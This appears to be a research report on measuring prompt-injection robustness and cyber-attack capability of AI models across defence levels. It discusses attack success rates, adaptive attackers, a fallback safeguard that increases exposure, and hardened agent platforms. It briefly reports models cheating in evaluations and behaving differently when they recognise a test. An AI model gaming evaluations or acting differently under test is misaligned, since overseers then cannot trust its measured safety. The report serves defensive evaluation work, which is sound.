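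The safeguards a customer gets depend on how they use the model. Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, always runs the probes. A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's API doesn't get the product safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so the figures for the bare model apply more closely to it.

### Results by task and number of attempts

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the result depends on the agent's task. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks, against agents that wrote code and agents that operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic repeated both tests for Opus 4.8 in May. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

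| Model and task | Safeguards off, 1 attempt | Safeguards off, 200 attempts | Safeguards on, 1 attempt | Safeguards on, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |

The 200-attempt columns show the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Shade had stopped finding successful attacks against the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version before the May test. The coding results therefore don't show that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.6.

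The safeguards helped much more against a single attempt than against 200. In the Opus 4.8 coding test, they cut the success rate per attempt by 70%. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts fell only from 23 to 15 out of 40, or by 35%. A claim that safeguards stop some percentage of attacks is therefore incomplete unless it says how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

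The graphical test of Opus 4.8 had 14 scenarios, so each one is worth about 7 percentage points. Safeguards appeared to make Opus 4.8 more vulnerable at 200 attempts because one scenario went from no successful attacks to one. The Opus 4.6 figures match successful attacks in 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. Even if the safeguards protected three scenarios and made none more vulnerable, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

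Anthropic thinks the rates in real use would probably be lower than those for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, because the test scenarios were simple, the agent could always find the injected text, and the attacker had practised against Claude.

To test web browsing, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The May test had 129 web environments, with 10 attempts in each. Extended thinking was again on for these results.

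| Model | Scenarios, safeguards off | Attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios, safeguards on | Attempts, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 31.5% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 40.0% | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 50.7% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.0% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |

Attackers succeeded in about as many scenarios against Opus 4.7 as against Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards off, but in 16 against Opus 4.7 and 60 against Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards on. Mythos Preview was far more robust than Opus 4.8 when neither had safeguards, but with safeguards on, attackers succeeded in 8 scenarios against Mythos Preview and 5 against Opus 4.8, a difference too small to say which is more robust. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then reused them on the other models, so the test may have missed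 weaknesses specific to those models.

In July, Anthropic published results for the same number of environments with auto mode on. Attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in 5 with May's safeguards. With auto mode, they succeeded in 1. Few published results cover three defence levels for the same model. The drop from 5 to 1 is based on very few successes.

Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work, as the blanket firewall rules did in the network tests. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced browser safeguards that raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic as the previous ones. Attackers succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios with the new safeguards and in 1 with the old. That difference could be due to chance, and most users would probably accept it in exchange for so many fewer interruptions.

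### Why repeated attempts fall short of the formula

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt against Opus 4.6 would have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, where *p* is 17.8%. That chance exceeds 78.6% after eight attempts and is nearly 100% after 200. In the actual test, the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%.

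The formula overshoots in the other tests as well. All these figures are for bare models with extended thinking.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 57.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
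| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Rounding accounts for part of the small gap in the last row. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give a prediction between 2.2% and 3.7%.

The gaps arise mainly because some scenarios are easy to attack, while in others every attempt fails. The clearest case is Opus 5 on the graphical interface. The attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario. The success rate there was about 7.5% per attempt, so 200 attempts were almost certain to produce at least one success.

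Suppose scenario *i* has its own success probability *p*ᵢ and there are *n* scenarios. Even if the attempts within each scenario are independent, the expected share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds is

(1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

This is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average *p*, and it is lower whenever the scenarios differ and the attacker has more than one attempt. As *k* grows, it approaches the share of scenarios in which the attack can work at all. The 200-attempt figure therefore mostly measures how many scenarios have a weakness, while the one-attempt figure also depends on how often an attempt succeeds in those scenarios.

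An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In these tests, the differences between scenarios evidently mattered more.

Working backwards from a large number of attempts is just as unreliable. Given only that 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, the simple formula would imply a success rate of about 0.8% per attempt. The actual rate was 17.8%, more than 20 times higher. Evaluators need to measure success at several attempt counts, because the success rates for one attempt and for many can't be calculated from each other.

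The average rate per attempt is still the right figure for some purposes, such as estimating how many agents a mass email will compromise. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of people whose agents read their mail. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, 10,000 copies will compromise 20 agents on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents have similar weaknesses, most mailings might compromise none of them and an occasional one might compromise hundreds.

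### Fixed and adaptive attack sets

A fixed, or static, set contains previously collected attacks, which a tester replays against each new model. This takes few resources, and every model faces the same attacks. In adaptive testing, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

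Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. The version in Anthropic's July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models had no added safeguards in this test, but other companies' models may have had some.

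These results and the browser test, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, made a strong impression. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

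In September, Anthropic published results from a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The model, the 40 coding scenarios and the 200 attempts per scenario were the same as before.

| Test of Opus 5 in coding | Attempts, bare model | Scenarios, bare model | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
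| Earlier attacker, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The attacker probably explains little of the rise between the first two rows. Anthropic ran the September tests with its misuse filters on, and the filters let through 57% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8. The last row differs because the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The probes cut the success rate per attempt by 80%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in every scenario.

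The stronger attacker also changed the comparison between models. Without probes, Claude Sonnet 5 was much more robust than Opus 5, with attacks on it succeeding in 19.47% of attempts, but the probes helped it less. With probes on, attacks succeeded in 15.76% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 18.21% against Opus 5.

Anthropic describes the new attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect such rates in practice. Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what the victim's agent is doing. Repeated attempts may also give a real attacker away, but the attacker can reduce this risk by buying access to the same product and practising on their own account, where the victim won't see the failures.

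Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the latest ones, so "adaptive" describes how Gray Swan developed the attacks better than it describes the final test. A real attacker could practise directly on Opus 5 and might do even better than Shade did.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes another design, in which the attacker refines a malicious email using the target's responses. The email then has to extract private information from varied conversations that the attacker hasn't seen, which is closer to the situation of someone emailing a stranger. Google also wants the attacks to be as strong as possible, because a weak attack's failure is little evidence that the target is secure.

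Human attackers can adapt more freely than a trained tool. Before Opus 4.8's release, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts won prizes for successful attacks on Claude and other companies' models, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, as in several of the automated tests. A contest like this is hard to repeat exactly because the participants and their methods change.

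Fixed sets are not perfectly repeatable either. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the misuse filters were on for that benchmark too. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fixed sets are also unfair to models that people attacked while collecting them, because they contain attacks designed for those models. Anthropic's September card leaves such models out of the comparison.

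Companies may also report results on different scales. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Subtracting that score from 1 doesn't make it comparable to the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a browser, because the tasks and attackers differed.

### A safeguard that passes tasks to a weaker model

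The September card was for Claude Fable 5.1, a public model with filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the cyber filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This limits the help a malicious user can get, but Opus 4.8 is easier to manipulate through prompt injection.

In the coding test with the earlier version of Shade, Anthropic sent the requests to Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 handled 95% of those that were answered. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker and no probes, 56.87% of attempts succeeded. All of these successes came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

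These zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that the filter sent to Opus 4.8. The filter may have sent the most effective attacks there because they looked most like hacking. Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the filter off to find out.

The browser test showed the same weakness. Fallback models handled about 16% of Fable 5.1's 1,100 attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a fallback and 0.9% of the rest. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, however, the success rates with and without the fallback were 0.06% and 0.07%, so a tester who had used only that benchmark would have concluded that the fallback was harmless.

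The fallback appears to be an exception to the rule that extra protection never makes a system less secure. It protects against misuse by the user but probably exposes the user to attacks by third parties. Whether it is worth having depends on which threat matters more.

With its other safeguards on, Fable 5.1 did well in most of the September tests. No attack succeeded in 110 browser scenarios with auto mode. On the graphical interface, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, both with and without probes. It did worst in coding, where the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and 36 of 40 scenarios with probes on. That test left out the action classifier, which is now part of the default setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so people who use that setting probably face less risk.

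The September card also corrected the results of some runs that Anthropic had labelled "without thinking" but that had used thinking because the API turned it on by default. With thinking off, the attack success rate against the bare Opus 5 on the graphical interface was 3.57%, about nine times the 0.39% reported in the July card.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the successor to Fable 5.1, released in November. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, but early testing recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer blocks should mean fewer requests reaching the weaker model. However, the 60% comes from testing in Anthropic's products, and an attack that looks like hacking may still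 trigger the filter as often as before. Cutting the September rates for Fable 5.1 by 60% would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the risk for Fable 5.2.

### Restricting the platform

Probes and classifiers monitor a model's inputs and outputs, but some attacks on an agent bypass the model. Niu, Qu and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of five models and three platforms in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (June 2026). The platforms run an agent continuously on the user's computer, with access to files, passwords and outside services.

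OpenClaw was the reference platform. NemoClaw separates the program that runs the agent from the one that carries out its commands. SeClaw is a hardened variant of OpenClaw with eight of the eleven defences the researchers looked for, including a sandbox and checks on add-ons. The researchers tested each combination on 406 tasks involving malicious add-ons, tampering with the agent's memory or settings, leaks of login details, or instructions hidden in documents. They planted fake login details and checked automatically whether these leaked. For hidden instructions, they checked whether the agent departed from the user's request.

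| Model | All attacks, OpenClaw | All attacks, NemoClaw | All attacks, SeClaw | Hidden instructions, OpenClaw | Hidden instructions, SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% | 61% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% | 58% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 17% | 23% |

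One class of attack used a malicious plugin, an add-on whose code runs inside the platform itself. It succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw and never on SeClaw. The choice of model made no difference because the plugin's code never passed through the model. SeClaw stopped the attack by not loading that kind of plugin at all, so its users can't use helpful plugins of that kind either.

For the other attacks, the effect of hardening depended heavily on the model. SeClaw cut GPT-5.4's overall attack success rate by more than two-thirds but barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Hidden instructions succeeded more often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw against three of the five models. With 100 tasks per combination, the six-point rises for Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance, while the 13-point rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro is borderline statistically significant.

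Niu and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse results on SeClaw to a notification form with required fields. The model filled in the fields and included passwords, which it had often left out when writing free-text notifications on OpenClaw. The same change helped GPT-5.4, which had been leaking passwords in free text.

The researchers found the largest differences between models on SeClaw, but this holds only for individual kinds of attack. For attacks that exposed secrets through the platform's log files, Gemini 3 Flash had a security score of 0.03 on SeClaw and Opus 4.6 had 0.91, where 1 is fully secure. Overall success rates varied more on OpenClaw, where they spanned 48 percentage points, than on SeClaw, where they spanned 31. The range was narrower on SeClaw mainly because the GPT models improved so much there.

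The overall attack success rate against Opus 4.6 stayed between 20% and 22% with and without hardening, but the rates for individual attack types changed. Malicious add-ons succeeded less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw (18% compared with 54%), while attacks on its memory and settings succeeded more often (32% compared with 10%). Its average security score, which gives partial credit when only some of the secrets leak, rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Hardening therefore helped Opus 4.6 if the evaluator weighs the damage, but made little difference if the evaluator counts successful attacks.

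Some of SeClaw's defences had little effect on the attacks they were meant to stop. Averaged over the five models, attacks on the agent's memory succeeded only about 1 percentage point less often than on OpenClaw, even though SeClaw checks the memory and can restore an earlier copy. Attacks using hidden instructions, which SeClaw tries to filter out, succeeded 6 points less often. A buyer reading SeClaw's list of defences would have concluded that it covered both kinds of attack.

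## Why results may not carry over from undefended to hardened targets

A buyer could not have predicted SeClaw's results from its list of defences or from the results on OpenClaw. Readers of security evaluations often need to make such predictions because the evaluator tested a different defence level from the one they care about. Transfer is the extent to which a result at one defence level predicts the result at another.

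Two common inferences depend on premises that people rarely state. The first is that if a model succeeds against undefended targets, it will also succeed against defended ones. The second is that defended targets are safe because a model failed against one of them.

### From success to danger

To get from success on an undefended target to success on a defended one, we have to assume that:

- the defended target has a flaw that the model can find and use
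- the model's methods still work when somebody or something reacts to them
- getting past the defences takes no skill that the model lacks.

The designers of an undefended test usually plant a flaw so that the task can be solved. The score therefore measures how often the model succeeds when a usable flaw exists. To predict the success rate on real targets, we also need to know what share of them have such a flaw. For example, if a model exploits 60% of planted flaws, and a quarter of well-patched networks contain a flaw that is no harder to find and use, the model would get into about 15% of those networks. Even a real flaw may be useless to an attacker. Irregular points out that the faulty code may not run in a company's configuration, or that the attacker's input may never reach it.

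The strongest models can succeed without planted flaws. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy, which had no planted route. Liu and colleagues saw agents find flaws that were not part of the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular open-source project. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents tested a real university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. So the absence of planted flaws is no longer a good reason to expect a strong model to fail. But these individual successes don't show what share of hardened systems have a usable flaw.

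A success can also depend on something that exists only in the test. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer from the test software, for example, hasn't shown that it can attack the target.

The assumption about reactions matters most for noisy attackers. Suppose two attackers always finish on an undefended network, one in 20 actions and the other in 200. If each action has an independent 1% chance of prompting a defender to end the attack, the first attacker will finish 82% of the time and the second 13%.

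Defenders don't always react quickly to noise, though, as the thousands of alerts in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* showed. A model that is noisy on an undefended target may also be able to work quietly when it has a reason to. An undefended score therefore can't tell us how much lower a defended one would be. Irregular has suggested adding challenges that the model must complete without triggering certain logs or alerts, which would measure this directly.

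Some defences also require methods that an attacker wouldn't otherwise need. In ExploitGym, some agents got past address randomisation by overwriting only part of a stored memory address, which has little use when addresses are predictable. Skills can also improve at very different rates, as Irregular's nearly flat evasion scores showed. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 22% on challenges involving robots. The robots were a different kind of target and not necessarily a better-defended one, but the gap shows that a high score in one area can be a poor predictor of performance in another.

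Failures carry over more reliably than successes. A model that fails against an undefended target will usually fail against the same target with defences added. There are exceptions, such as the hidden instructions that worked more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro on SeClaw than on OpenClaw.

### From failure to safety

Concluding that defended targets are safe because a model failed to breach one means assuming that the model had as much time and money as a real attacker would give it, that attackers won't adapt to the defence, and that newer models won't succeed where this one failed. It also means generalising from one defended target to all of them, although another may have good patching and poor monitoring, or the reverse.

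Every test has a limited budget, and the limit can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least 6 of the 11 completed runs as failures. A real attacker may be willing to spend longer on a valuable target than a test allows.

A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defences. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, and that the testers got around this by trying again. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.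 If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, its failure there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers broke 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally looked almost unbreakable. Attackers can also adapt to defences on a network. Liu and colleagues saw agents alter their attack code to get past protective software on the machines. An attack that once took exceptional skill can also become routine after someone publishes the technique.

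Newer models can soon succeed where earlier ones failed. Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, was unsolved in April but solved in May. Sol, a model from July, failed on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded.

A failed attack shows only that a particular model, with a particular budget and set of methods, did not break a particular target. This can reassure a company if its likely attackers have weaker models and less money than the testers did. But the company would need to check again whenever those attackers gained access to a stronger model.

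### Success rates, rankings and trends

Even if a model's success rate doesn't carry over to hardened targets, other parts of the result might. Suppose defences cut every model's success rate by three-quarters. The undefended rates would then be four times the hardened rates, but an undefended test would still rank the models correctly and show the proportional improvement from one model to the next.

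The evidence that results carry over is weakest for success rates. In ExploitGym, the share of exploits that still worked with protections on ranged from 0% to 29%, depending on the model, and SeClaw helped some models far more than others. An analyst therefore cannot estimate a model's score on hardened targets by reducing its undefended score by a standard amount.

Rankings have carried over somewhat better. The three strongest models in ExploitGym finished in the same order with protections on as with them off, both overall and within each group of targets. But three models would keep their overall order by chance one time in six. Wang and colleagues also reran only the exploits that had already worked without protections, so a model that had solved more tasks had more chances to succeed again. The other four models all fell to zero with protections on, so they can't be ranked against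 each other.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the old and new V8 flaws, Irregular's real systems and Zero Energy. When one model is so much stronger, it will probably still lead at a different level of defence, though the two models nearly tied on evasion.

Smaller leads are less reliable, and a ranking can reverse. On OpenClaw, attackers succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on SeClaw they succeeded less than half as often against GPT-5.4 as against Gemini. Rankings can also differ between two undefended tests. In AISI's study, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a range called The Last Ones. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also notes that a model may stall on a range because it can't sustain a long plan,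 even if it has the necessary hacking skills.

Buyers of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) face the same problem. *From Controlled to the Wild* argues that current benchmarks give limited guidance on which of these agents will do best against real targets. One reason is that a ranking applies to a model together with the agent framework, the software that runs it. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, results in attack-and-defence contests differed by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the two were matched. A new framework could therefore change the ranking even if the models and defences stayed the same.

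Nearly all the evidence on trends comes from undefended tasks. AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long a person would need to do them. In April, UK minister Liz Kendall wrote that AISI had found frontier capabilities doubling every four months, down from every eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. AISI's estimates agreed with those of METR, a non-profit research group, which put the doubling time for software-engineering tasks at about 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

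These figures depend partly on the compute limit used in testing. AISI found that raising the limit changes both how difficult a task models can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve. An evaluator who keeps the same limit for years may underestimate recent progress, because newer models can make better use of longer runs.

Nobody has published a long enough series of results on the same hardened target to show whether the trend there is similar. AISI has results for three models on Zero Energy, one at 0% and two at 100%, which isn't enough to estimate a rate of progress. The first model to take over The Last Ones appeared in April, and the first to solve Zero Energy appeared about five months later, in September. This might be a rough estimate of the delay between success on undefended networks and on hardened ones, but it is a single interval, and the ranges and the models'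 developers were different. The next step, to networks with a capable security team, could take more or less time.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A test can't rank models or show whether they are improving if it is so hard that every model scores about 0% (a floor effect) or so easy that every model scores about 100% (a ceiling effect).

A simple formula shows how these effects can distort comparisons between defence levels. Let *a* be a model's ability and *b* the difficulty of a target, and suppose that the chance of success is

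1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the target's difficulty. In this invented example, the undefended target has difficulty 0, the hardened one has difficulty 4, and each new generation of models gains two points of ability.

| Generation | Ability | Undefended target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
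| 3 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

With ten runs per test, an evaluator would probably see no successes against the hardened target in generations 1 and 2, and no failures against the undefended one in generations 4 and 5. Testing only the hardened target would show no progress at first and then a jump from 12% to 50%, even though ability had risen steadily. An evaluator who tested only the undefended target would conclude that progress had stopped just as hardened targets were becoming vulnerable. The difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy may likewise make the improvement look more sudden than it was.

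The formula assumes that a single ability determines success on both undefended and hardened targets. If that is true, models rank in the same order on both, apart from chance variation and ties at 0% or 100% success. But if a defence requires a separate skill, such as evasion, a model can improve on undefended targets without improving on hardened ones, and the order can change.

Published results show both floor and ceiling effects. Neither Sol nor Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, so those challenges can't show which model came closer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so later models can't score higher. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). But he thought evaluators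 were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin has a commercial interest in that view, but the ceiling scores support it.

Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by including targets of varied difficulty. Irregular aims for enough easy challenges to set a baseline, enough hard ones to test the best models, and enough in between to tell models apart. Partial progress can show whether a model that scores zero is getting closer to success, and time and cost can still distinguish models when they all succeed.

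### Why the pass rates of separate layers can't be multiplied

If nobody has tested a system with all its defences on, an analyst may try to calculate the result from tests of each layer. For example, if two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks (10% × 10%) will get past both.

However, two filters trained on similar examples may well have the same blind spots. Suppose that 5% of attacks always defeat both. Each filter then misses another 5% of all attacks, which is 5/95, or about 5.26%, of the remaining 95%. If the misses among those remaining attacks are independent, the share of attacks that get past both filters is

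5% + 95% × (5.26%)² ≈ 5.3%.

The share of attacks that get past both filters is more than five times the 1% expected if the filters failed independently. The second filter stops 90% of all attacks but only about 47% of those that get past the first, because the first has already removed most of the attacks that the second would catch.

More filters of the same kind would hardly help. If a third filter had the same miss rate and the same blind spot, multiplying the miss rates would predict that 0.1% of attacks get through, but the true figure would be about 5.01%. An adaptive attacker could do much better by finding out which attacks are in the 5% blind spot and sending only those, since all of them would get through.

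Multiplying the two miss rates can also make the defences look worse than they are. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, multiplying gives a joint rate of 1%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0%, if no attack defeats both filters, to 10%, if they miss exactly the same attacks. A company choosing a second filter should therefore look for one that catches what the first misses, even if another product has a better overall score.

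ExploitGym shows that such results can be far from independent, though it compares attackers, not filters. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. If their successes had been independent, both models would have solved about 21 of the same tasks (157 × 120 / 898), but they had 91 in common. Some flaws are probably easier for any model to exploit, just as some attacks are harder for any filter to catch.

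On a network, an attacker can also use one layer of defence to defeat another. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, for example, the attacker got the new administrator password from the defender's monitoring tools. Separate tests of the password and the monitoring software would not have revealed this.

Testing all the layers together avoids the problem. If that is too expensive, a tester can run the second filter on the attacks that got past the first. Multiplying the first filter's miss rate by the second's miss rate on those attacks gives the correct joint miss rate for the attacks in the test.

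### The case for keeping undefended tests

Undefended tests are still worth running, partly because they are cheap and fast. Ghanem says AISI chose automated tests early on partly because it often has only a short time with a new model before its release. AISI reports that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A hardened range may also be cheap to run once it exists, but Zero Energy took five months to build.

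Undefended targets can also give early warning, because weaker models make measurable progress on them while still scoring zero on hardened targets. AISI used short tasks and undefended ranges to compare closed models with open-weight ones. It found in mid-2026 that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to prepare. The Zero Energy range would have given no estimate of the gap, because even Sol failed there and the weaker open models would almost certainly have failed too. AISI cautions that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

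An early warning can turn out to be a false alarm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives the example of phishing. Language models were good at writing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Phishing fell sharply that year, which an industry group attributed to the closure of a free web domain service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had limited attackers. The example predates models that can carry out a whole attack, so it gives little reason to dismiss recent results, but it shows why evaluators should ask whether attackers lack the skill being tested.

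Tests that the best models have saturated still have some uses. According to Irregular, they can be used to confirm that a model has reached a given level, notice when a new version has got worse, compare smaller models and measure specific skills.

Many real systems are weakly defended, so an undefended test may be fairly realistic for them. Kendall's letter warned that "attackers go where defences are weakest" and that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size, according to Computer Weekly. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC considered it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. For an organisation in the more vulnerable group, results from The Last Ones may be more relevant than those from Zero Energy, if an attacker can first get into its network.

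## What a report across defence levels should contain

A company can tell which results apply to its own network only if evaluators describe their targets in enough detail. The table below lists what a report should state for each defence level. The right-hand column gives these details for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The entries come from the accounts by Help Net Security and Mathur. "Not given" means that neither account includes the information, although AISI's full paper may include some of it.

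| Field | What to state | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Date of the latest patches; any planted flaws | Patches from before September 2026; no planted route |
| Access and configuration | Each control, on or off | On: separate forests, single sign-on, administrators' workstation, signed or encrypted traffic. Off: Credential Guard and related protections |
| Automated blocking | The software and its settings | Endpoint protection on; settings not given |
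| Detection | What raises alerts, and who reads them | No security team to read alerts |
| Response | People or AI agents on duty | None |
| Starting access | Planned and actual | Planned: outside the protected network. Actual: internal services within reach, but no passwords |
| Model version | Checkpoint and reasoning effort | GPT-6.2 Astra; checkpoint and effort not given |
| Agent software | Name, version, tools, internet access | Kali Linux, no internet; agent software not given |
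| Safeguards | Each one, on or off | Cyber safeguards off |
| Attempt budget | Limit per run | Limit not given; median use 73.1 million tokens |
| Goal | The event that counts as success | Recovering one administrator's password hash |
| Runs | Started, completed, excluded (with reasons) | 12 started, 12 completed, none excluded |
| Successes | Number and 95% interval | 12 (74% to 100%) |
| Partial progress | Steps reached in failed runs | No failed runs |
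| Detection results | Alerts, time to detection and containment | Not given |
| Service kept running | Share of legitimate work that still went through | Not given; the range had no real users |
| Cost | Total for all runs, in tokens and dollars | Median $168 per run; total not given |
| Known setup errors | Each error and whom it helped | A misconfigured router helped the attacker |

Each further defence level would get its own column. Ideally, the test conditions would differ only in the first five rows, which describe the defences. If the goal or the starting access also changes, the columns describe separate experiments.

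The missing budget limit matters mainly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have failed because it ran out of tokens. Neither account gives how far Sol got or how many attempts it made, and three failures would be much weaker evidence than twelve.

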